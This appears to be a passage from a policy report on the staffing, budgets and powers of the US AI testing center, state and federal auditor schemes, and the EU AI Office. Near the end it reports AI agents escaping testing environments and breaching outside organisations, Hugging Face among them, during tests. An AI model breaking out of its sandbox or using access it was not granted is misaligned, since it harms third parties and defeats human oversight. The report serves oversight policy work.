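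Congress gave the center $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology, and spread it over 2025 and 2026, bringing its funding to about $15 million in each of those years. Britain's institute has six times as much, or nine times as much if the loan is excluded.

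The center probably has between 25 and 45 staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has more than three times as many, and that institute has over 100 technical specialists plus other staff. The budget suggests a similar number. If each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, $15 million pays for at most 42 people and $10 million for 28. Neither figure includes experts on loan from other agencies.

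These people work in six teams, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Four cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the security of AI agents, and the general abilities of American and foreign models. A fifth studies how people use AI in practice, and the sixth manages agreements with companies and helps develop guidelines. No team's description includes facility inspection or compute accounts.

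On 30 September 2026, the same page listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time". It gave no reason, but the loan was meant to end that day, the last of the fiscal year. One team still accepted researchers through a fellowship scheme run by the National Academies.

The center has offices in Washington and San Francisco, so engineers can join without leaving the area where many AI companies are based. It employs only US citizens, which avoids much of the British institute's trouble with security clearances but excludes many good researchers.

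### Tests by agreement

In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The center also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government who can take part in the tests. Some testing takes place in classified settings.

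A center of 40 people needs this help because it can't employ specialists in every danger. A weapons laboratory already has chemists who know which step in making a nerve agent is hard, so the center can supply the AI engineers and borrow a chemist for a few weeks.

An assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what such a small team can do. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and a week later the British and American testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had the model attempt the same kind of 32-step network attack that the British institute had used that spring. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged step 28.5.

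The testers also asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of a target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers had to skip some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, but they gave the government a useful answer within seven days.

Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to follow the center's advice. Transformer also notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. This is weak evidence that the center finds less, since companies can't publish classified findings, but it suggests that the British testers have more influence on the finished models.

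Other agencies have taken on work that might have gone to the center. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. It lets the National Security Agency's director decide when developers may see the results, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026). These agencies already have staff with security clearances. But CISA has lost a large share of its workforce and needs about 600 more employees, according to Government Executive (2026), so it will be looking for some of the same cyber specialists as the center.

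### What happened in 2026

The center's leadership and reporting lines changed several times in seven months:

- **April:** Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days. Chris Fall replaced him.
- **May:** The Commerce Department announced the three new agreements, then deleted a section of its website about them.
- **June:** The administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.
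- **20 July:** Fall resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.
- **October:** The White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials.
- **8 November:** The Associated Press reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

People disagree about why the two directors left. The Commerce Department says it simply chose someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer says the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. After Fall left, a Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had forced out both men.

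Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, so the center had an experienced science administrator for those three months. But the department promised to name a permanent successor within weeks and still hadn't done so almost 16 weeks later, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

The halt in publishing was only partial, at least at first. The Kimi K3 assessment came out in late July, and the center also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which it had completed on 8 July (CAISI, 2026). So the restriction seems to have applied mainly to American models. Khanna says the center also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan required it to study them.

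### The effect on the experts

The Associated Press reports that people have left the center but doesn't say how many or why. In July, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, was still the center's head of AI safety, and the publication Transformer described the center's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. This evidence is not enough to show that the year's events drove experts away.

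The American center will probably struggle to recruit researchers. The British institute competes with industry pay partly by offering early access to models and freedom to publish. The American center can still offer early access, but it has lost most of its freedom to publish. Researchers at AI companies might also hesitate to take a government job having seen a director removed after four days, reportedly because of where he used to work.

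Moving three senior officials would also be a serious loss for an organisation of about 40 people. Its six teams have six or seven members each, and the three who move may well be the ones who train and supervise the others.

The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Government Executive described low morale in Cairncross's office in June and said some of its staff were thinking of leaving, so officials who move there from the center might not find it a more stable place to work.

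### The case for moving closer to the White House

In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, then delayed and later approved GPT-5.6. By Transformer's account, the center played only a marginal role in these decisions. It seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company had to take it offline, but the results made little difference. Experts who work alongside decision-makers are more likely to be heard. A White House official similarly attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

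(Not everyone agrees that the center was ignored. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, reports that the White House had made its work one of the main ways of judging whether a new model was a big advance.)

Closeness to the White House could also bring the center more money, because an official who relies on its work is more likely to defend its budget. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the center could use more resources and had to be able to recruit talented people for tours of duty, even though private employers pay much more.

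The British institute also has close ties to political leaders. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. But the institute kept publishing its findings, so outsiders could see whether ministers ignored them. Critics of the American move fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, and nobody outside government could easily tell if they did.

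If the center is going to see dangerous models before the British institute does, as the White House wanted in September, its staff need to be able to report bad news safely. Congress could set a deadline for publishing each assessment, with sensitive details removed, and require the secretary to explain in writing why a director was dismissed.

### What a larger center would cost

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated the resources the center would need to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. A limited version would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The researchers talked to AI evaluation organisations and compared the staffing estimates with staffing at similar bodies, including the British institute.

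Most of the cost is staff. The estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Multiplying that by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST gives about $350,000 for each technical employee. The $195,200 salary is almost the same as the British institute's top rate and less than half of what a senior machine-learning engineer earns at a frontier developer.

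The table breaks down the $84 million. The Institute for Progress gives the first four amounts. The next four are calculated backward from the total using its percentages: 10% of salaries for overhead, then 10% of the resulting sum for contracts and 8% for computing power. The staff numbers are based on $350,000 per person.

| Item | Cost a year | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
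| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Managers and support staff | $12.7 million | – |
| Other overhead | $6.5 million | – |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million | – |
| Computing power | $5.7 million | – |
| **Total** | **$84 million** | **about 150** |

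The first item pays for leading researchers, joint projects with the Pentagon's research agency and events that bring in outside ideas. The second pays for the people who write the tests, including those for hidden backdoors in foreign models. The third pays for the people who run the tests, read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning and work with the intelligence agencies. The fourth pays for briefings, standards meetings and help for companies that want to protect their models from theft.

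The $84 million may be slightly high. The Institute for Progress allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. At that ratio, support staff would cost $5 million to $9 million instead of $12.7 million, and the total would fall to between $74 million and $79 million.

It may be too low in another way, because it assumes that tests can last for many years without major updates, so the people who write them can later move to other work. But by July 2026, the strongest American models were already completing the 32-step attack in six or seven out of ten attempts. A test that the best models nearly always pass can't show how much better the next one is, so the center would probably need most of those 70 people permanently.

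A limited center would have about 45 technical staff if it divided its money the same way. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, set some standards and hold two meetings a year with industry. Its staff would have little time to help the intelligence agencies decide what to look for abroad.

The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. That comparison isn't very useful, because a test costs about the same to write in either country. The number of models and the range of dangers are a better guide to how many people the center needs.

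### What the estimate leaves out

The $84 million pays for testing and research. It doesn't cover datacenter technicians, travel to sites, auditors who check training records or lawyers who can defend a finding in court.

The earlier examples can be used to estimate the added cost roughly. If 250 of the 500 datacenters were in the United States, quarterly visits by teams of four would take 80 inspectors, who would cost $28 million a year at $350,000 each. Sixty resident inspectors at ten developers would add $21 million, bringing the total to $133 million. Technicians would cost less than AI researchers, but some of the savings would be spent on lawyers and investigators.

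Inspections would also require new powers, since the center's agreements are voluntary and its staff have no right to enter a datacenter. For the same reasons as in Britain, it would be better to give those powers to a separate inspectorate that the center advises.

### The money on offer

None of the proposals furthest along in 2026 would pay for a full center. The last column of the table estimates how many technical staff each amount could support, assuming the Institute for Progress's costs and division of spending.

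| Proposal | Amount a year | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026, including half the loan | $15 million | 27 |
| House bill on the center | $20 million | 35 |
| Limited center | $26 million | 46 |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million | 48 |
| Fully equipped center | $84 million | 149 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | 177 |

The president's request consists of $11 million in base funding and $16 million to rapidly test frontier models, study Chinese models and assess AI progress. The administration wrote the request before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the money would pay for little more than the limited version.

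In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the center in law. FedScoop points out that the center has existed only by decision of the executive branch. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and limit how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the amount to $100 million and removing the hiring limit, but withdrew both amendments because he couldn't yet say what the right numbers were. A House rule also prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

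Without the loan, $20 million would double the center's income. But authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and Congress must pass a separate spending bill to provide it. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The executive branch could act sooner. NIST has about $1.1 billion for its laboratories, and the Institute for Progress says NIST's leaders have considerable freedom in how they spend 70% of it. Raising the center's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money. Other laboratories would lose that funding. A later director could also take it back from the center, which makes it a poor basis for hiring people into long careers.

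Another bill would create a charitable foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work, including fellowships that bring experts into government. The foundation could help the center recruit, but it shouldn't take money for this from frontier developers, who would then be helping to pay the people who test their models.

### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

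Illinois has avoided most of these costs by making each large developer buy its own inspection. Its law, passed in 2026, covers frontier developers whose revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days before the requirement applies.

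According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law requires a developer to write and publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, update it each year, report on new models before releasing them and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The auditor checks whether the developer has met these duties and assesses its internal controls, meaning the procedures it uses to make sure it does.

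The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have proven competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, which can't depend on the audit's result.

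Suppose a company's plan says it will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a named executive must approve the results before release. The auditor would look for the test report and the approval, compare their dates with the release date, and interview the people involved. This is valuable because companies under pressure to release a model may skip steps. But if the tests were too easy, the company could follow its plan and still release a dangerous model. The audit Illinois defines mainly checks whether a company follows its plan, and judging whether the plan is good enough takes a different kind of expertise.

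### The federal draft and licensed auditors

A draft federal bill goes further. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act for discussion in June 2026. It would have the center license private "independent verification organizations", and every large frontier developer would have to hire one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes how this would work:

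1. The center's director licenses organisations that want to audit developers.
2. Each large developer hires one, which audits it twice a year and whenever the director asks.
3. The auditor checks that the company has complied with the law, and also judges whether its plans reduce catastrophic risks to an acceptable level.
4. The auditor reports to the director. It may refer violations to federal or state attorneys general, and must do so if a catastrophe may be imminent.

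The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Jay Obernolte's office states that the director could revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The center would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, could charge fees to auditors and developers, and could pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale. Fees and its own pay rates would give it some of the advantages that nuclear and bank regulators have.

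The draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. A later bill by Obernolte, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the words "Independent Evaluation" in its full title.

The dispute with the states also affects auditors. DLA Piper says the federal bill could override the Illinois law, and the bill's own audit rules would expire after three years. A firm deciding whether to spend two years recruiting and training auditors can't be sure that anyone will have to use its services. Virginia has been more cautious and told officials to study whether licensed auditors would work.

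New York relies on a government office instead of requiring audits. The state's RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers from 1 January 2027, and they will register with an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that registration has opened. Companies must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Bank supervisors know how to question a company about its records, but the office will need AI specialists to recognise when an incident report omits important information.

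### Who the auditors are and who pays them

No auditors of frontier developers have been licensed under the federal plan, because the bill hasn't passed. Illinois has set a standard of competence for auditors, but the first audits under its law are more than a year away.

Each of the likely auditors has some of the necessary skills. Accounting firms know how to trace records and stay independent, but few of their staff have trained a large model. Nonprofits such as METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, know more about models but less about tracing records and staying independent. Security companies can break into a developer's systems and find weak controls. An auditor that met the Illinois standard would probably need people from at least two of these backgrounds, as Brundage and colleagues expect for their second level of assurance.

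Their estimate of $1 million or more for an audit at that level gives a rough idea of how many people the federal plan would need. Auditing ten developers twice a year would cost at least $20 million, which would pay for about 57 specialists at $350,000 each. Auditing each developer once a year, as in Illinois, would take about half as many.

Under both schemes the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the crudest kind of corruption, but an auditor will still know that it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. It has only about ten possible clients, so losing one would hurt its business. Developers might also learn which auditors ask the fewest questions and choose those.

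The center could avoid much of this by assigning auditors to developers and paying them from a levy, much as the NRC assigns its own inspectors and bills the plants. The draft's power to charge fees might provide the money, though Congress would have to change the rule that developers hire their own auditors.

The federal draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Without that protection, small organisations might refuse the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the fear of being sued helps keep auditors careful. A limit on damages would be better than complete immunity, as long as it didn't protect reckless auditors.

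### What the state still has to know

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, argues that private auditors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same technology as the developers. They can also hire faster and pay more. But the government's own testers finished the Kimi K3 assessment in only a week. Most of the center's delays in 2026 came from decisions about leadership and publication. Outside auditors wouldn't fix those delays, because the center would still have to license the auditors and act on their reports.

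To do that well, it needs people who could carry out the audit themselves, because two honest auditors could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether it can carry out an attack. Kimi K3, for example, completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an auditor who made three attempts would see no success 73% of the time (0.9³), and one who made ten would see none 35% of the time. An auditor would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

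The result also depends on how much computing power the model may use and whether the testers have switched off its safeguards. A reviewer with no testing experience might not think to ask about any of this. Revoking a licence because of obsolete methods also requires expertise, since only someone who follows the research closely can tell which methods are obsolete.

The center could need only a few reviewers. Suppose two experts spend three weeks on each of the 20 reports, four people spend four weeks repeating the main tests from each of five audits, and three people spend four weeks a year examining each of five licensed auditors. That comes to 260 person-weeks a year, or about six people working 44 weeks each. The center could spare six people, but they would have to be among its best, and the audits would work badly if they left.

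The center's licensing staff might well leave, because auditors would be looking for people with their skills. The 57 specialists in the example probably outnumber the center's entire staff today. An auditor that charges developers $1 million per audit isn't bound by the federal pay scale, and someone who has licensed auditors for two years would be very useful to a firm that wanted a licence. The center would need a rule barring licensing staff from joining an auditor they had recently reviewed, though this would make those jobs harder to fill.

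Private auditing therefore reduces the number of experts the state has to employ but not the number the country needs. Its main advantage is that it may attract some people who would never work for the government. In the short run, though, most auditors would have to come from the developers, the evaluation nonprofits and the center. A government that wanted both a strong center and good private auditors would have to pay to train new people, for instance by having licensed auditors take on trainees who work at the center for part of each year.

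Licensing also gives the center's leaders new powers. Under the draft, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who could order extra audits of a company or withdraw its auditor's licence. A director who answered informally to the White House could be pressured to use those powers against a company the president disliked, or to spare one he favoured. Putting the center into law wouldn't prevent that by itself, because the secretary could still replace the director. Such pressure would be easier to resist if the center had to publish its reasons for each licence decision and auditors could appeal to a court.

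## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office can make a developer cooperate, unlike the British institute and the American center. It opened in Brussels in 2024 as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and fine the companies that make them. But only about 70 of its staff work on enforcement, and it has struggled to hire more.

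### What the office can demand

The AI Office's powers cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and apply to any company that offers one in the EU. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons.

The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those aren't enough. The first formal step is a request under the European Commission's *Article 91* for the documents that developers must keep and any other information needed to judge whether they comply. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

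Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the testers may ask for the model's weights, its source code and as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also make the company stop logging their activity, so that it can't learn the test questions. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to have such deep access only at the third of their four levels of assurance.

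A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for refusing to provide information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the limit at 3% for this too, so a developer can't count on a smaller fine by withholding evidence of a violation.

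The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before finishing its investigation.

It is less clear whether officials can interview a developer's staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to do so, but none of the three articles mentions interviews. The right may come from the office's separate powers over AI systems (finished products such as chatbots). When the office supervises these, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives it the powers of national product safety authorities. Agence Europe reports that a draft by EU governments gave visiting officials access to a company's premises, employees and data. If the interview right comes from those powers, officials could question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT but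 might have to argue that they can also ask how the company trained the model behind it.

### Datacenters and training records

The testing rules mention access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. This probably means a remote connection to the computers that run it, because the rules contain no procedure for visiting a building or counting chips.

The rules don't mention training logs either, but the office could probably request them. Developers must notify the office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). To check whether a developer should have notified it, the office would need to know how much computing power the training run used.

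Suppose a developer says that a run used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run should have taken 6.25 million chip-hours. If the developer's cloud bills show 8 million chip-hours for the same job, the run used about 1.15 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold.

The developer supplies both the logs and the bills, which weakens this check. Article 91 lets the office question the company that provides the model, but not the owner of the datacenter where the model was trained. Many of those datacenters are also outside Europe. Gardhouse and colleagues note that even within the EU, the Commission can't use physical force against a company that refuses to cooperate, so it would need help from national authorities.

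The office therefore has strong powers to evaluate models and some power to audit training runs on paper. EU countries would probably have to provide the facility inspectors.

### How many people work there

The published staffing figures look inconsistent, mainly because they cover different groups.

| Staff | Who the figure covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125 | The whole office | Autumn 2025 |
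| More than 140 | The whole office | Spring or summer 2026 |
| Over 40 | AI safety unit | Spring or summer 2026 |
| 36 | AI safety unit | Late July 2026 |
| 71 | Safety unit and regulation and compliance unit | Late July 2026 |
| About 40 | Further posts in those two units | During 2027 |

The last two figures come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Subtracting the safety unit from the 71 leaves roughly 30 to 35 people in the regulation and compliance unit. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the office's other units, which work on subjects such as robotics, health and innovation. About half the staff therefore work outside the two enforcement units.

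The count of 36 comes from The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and "over 40" comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. Virkkunen's figure seems to be the earlier one, so new hiring doesn't explain the difference. One count may include assistants or staff on loan, or some people may have left.

McNeil reports that 38 more people will monitor AI companies. These are probably the same posts as the 40 or so expected during 2027, so adding the two figures would likely count them twice. If so, most of the "new team" had not yet arrived when the powers took effect.

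Virkkunen was answering a Polish member of the European Parliament (MEP), who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she replied that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps.

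That is a fair answer on cyberattacks. But a majority of 40 people could be as few as 21, compared with more than a hundred technical specialists in London. A security expert may also lack the experience of training large models that an auditor needs.

### How many it needs

In May 2026, five MEPs from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources weren't growing in line with its tasks. A change to the AI Act has since made the office responsible for many AI products as well as the models behind them.

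The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, it judged the office's projected staff and budget too small for its enforcement work. The German MEP Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that figure without a calculation. Neither account breaks the work down into tasks and hours, so it's better to treat both numbers as informed judgments than as measurements.

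The American estimates provide a rough check on Voss's figure of about 200. The Institute for Progress's fully equipped center would have about 110 people working on tests, standards and monitoring, and six auditors for each of ten developers would add 60. With the 30 to 35 people now in the compliance unit, the total is also about 200, or about 140 without the auditors.

The match with Voss is partly luck, and the office could manage with fewer people if it shared tests with the British institute. But the calculation suggests that 160 is a reasonable target for an office that mainly evaluates models, and that regular audits of every frontier developer would take more people.

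If the office fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. Reaching 160 by the end of 2030 would then require a net gain of about 16 a year. If a tenth of the staff left each year, the office would have to hire around 30 people a year, which is more than the IAEA recruits.

Money may also limit hiring. The Center for Future Generations, another think tank, put the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of what the British taskforce started with. The office can recover the cost of supervising AI systems from companies that break the rules, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. Unlike the NRC, which charges every company it oversees, the office collects nothing under this provision from companies that comply. It would be hard to pay permanent staff from such unpredictable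 income.

### Why hiring is slow

In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. It appears to have missed that target, since months into 2026 Virkkunen put its staff at "more than 140".

Transformer describes several obstacles, including fixed pay scales. Recent job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said these salaries would be good in almost any sector except AI.

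Pay is a better explanation for the office losing candidates to AI companies than for losing them to London. EU staff pay very little tax, whereas a British specialist on the institute's top salary of £145,000 takes home roughly £89,000 (about $119,000) after income tax and national insurance. The best-paid jobs in Brussels may therefore be worth nearly as much after tax.

The citizenship rule puts the office at a bigger disadvantage to London, because the office's staff must be EU citizens while the British institute also hires foreigners. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says there are very few European AI experts to choose from. Many move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels.

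The Office also faces pressure to balance its staff across the EU's 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, doubts that any written rule requires this and thinks it's more likely an unspoken political wish. The pressure slows hiring and further shrinks the pool of candidates. If the three best candidates for a small team all come from Germany, a manager may feel obliged to keep looking.

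Finally, hiring takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. This should be the easiest obstacle to remove, because these applicants have already accepted the pay and the move to Brussels. The Commission could copy the British exemptions from ordinary recruitment without changing its salaries or its citizenship rule.

Filling senior posts can take a long time. Applications for a lead scientific adviser, who would help evaluate models, closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant in autumn 2025. On 30 July 2026, 19 months after the deadline and three days before enforcement began, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and control of AI systems.

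The safety unit also had no permanent head in autumn 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, which announced Abate's appointment, doesn't mention whether the unit now has a permanent head.

The office can attract good people, but it has been slow to attract many of them. Friederike Grosse-Holz joined its safety unit from the British institute, and other early recruits included Jan Brauner from Oxford and Simon Möller from Google. At least two of the office's 125 staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

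### Evaluators and advisers from outside

The office can get around some of these obstacles by hiring contractors. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including testing AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. It can also keep a list of independent experts and choose evaluators from it without running a new selection process each time.

Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and any owners, managers or staff the expert shares with them. Such links don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might leave very few evaluators, since many with experience of frontier models gained it by testing them for developers. The developer may object that an expert lacks independence, but the Commission makes the choice, which is safer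 than the American schemes in which developers choose their own auditors.

The office also has a scientific panel of 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to test models and can alert the office to a systemic risk, which may prompt an evaluation. The Commission can also appoint them as evaluators. Their fields include cyberattacks, the security of developers and the measurement of computing power.

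The panel can recruit people the office can't. The European Commission's membership list includes 13 people from outside the EU, among them the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, an American who co-wrote "Frontier AI Auditing", though no country may have more than three members.

Most of the 60 experts have jobs elsewhere, chiefly at universities. If each gave the office 20 days a year, together they would supply 1,200 days, about as much as adding six full-time employees to a safety unit of about 40. They are more useful for reviewing a difficult finding than for reading the documents that developers send in every week.

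Contractors could do much more of the testing, but the office, like the American center, would still need its own experts to check their work.

### Waiting for Mythos

The office's difficulty getting access to Anthropic's Mythos shows how little it could do before August. The British institute had tested the model by April 2026, but the EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

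During those months, OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models. Anthropic declined to meet MEPs and ENISA to discuss Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, a Commission spokesperson responded that the office would make sure it got access after August if necessary. The Commission has also promised a plan for giving its evaluators access to frontier models.

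The new powers should prevent such a long wait for a model on sale in Europe, but they may help less with one that a company is still testing or has released only to selected partners. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that, according to lawyers, the AI Act's research exemption puts testing out of the office's reach. If they are right, the office may still depend on companies' goodwill when a warning would be most useful.

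Goodwill probably depends on expertise too, and the British institute has a longer record of finding flaws that developers missed.

### The first four months

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

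Many of the questions concerned copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their models from theft, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked about the physical protection of their infrastructure, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The office has therefore begun to ask about datacenters, though only in writing. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

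The requests followed two serious incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests. Both developers voluntarily gave documents to the office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

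The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control over AI models. Virkkunen told its members that the first requests covered security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

Accounts of these months mention no fines or compulsory evaluations. That isn't surprising so early, because the office must read the replies and give a company at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before fining it. The office also has to decide whether the research exemption covers a model that attacks other companies during a test. The argument for the exemption seems weaker once a test has harmed outsiders, but a court may have to settle the question.

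Politics could also affect the outcome. President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so its leaders may hesitate to fine an American developer even if the technical staff have a strong case. An independent agency would be better protected from that pressure, but it would face the same shortage of experts.

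The two incidents at least fall within the expertise of the office's current staff. If a developer replies that its testing environment is now secure, a cybersecurity specialist can examine the environment's design and try to break out. The office would need different specialists to judge whether the next model is more likely to attempt a breakout.
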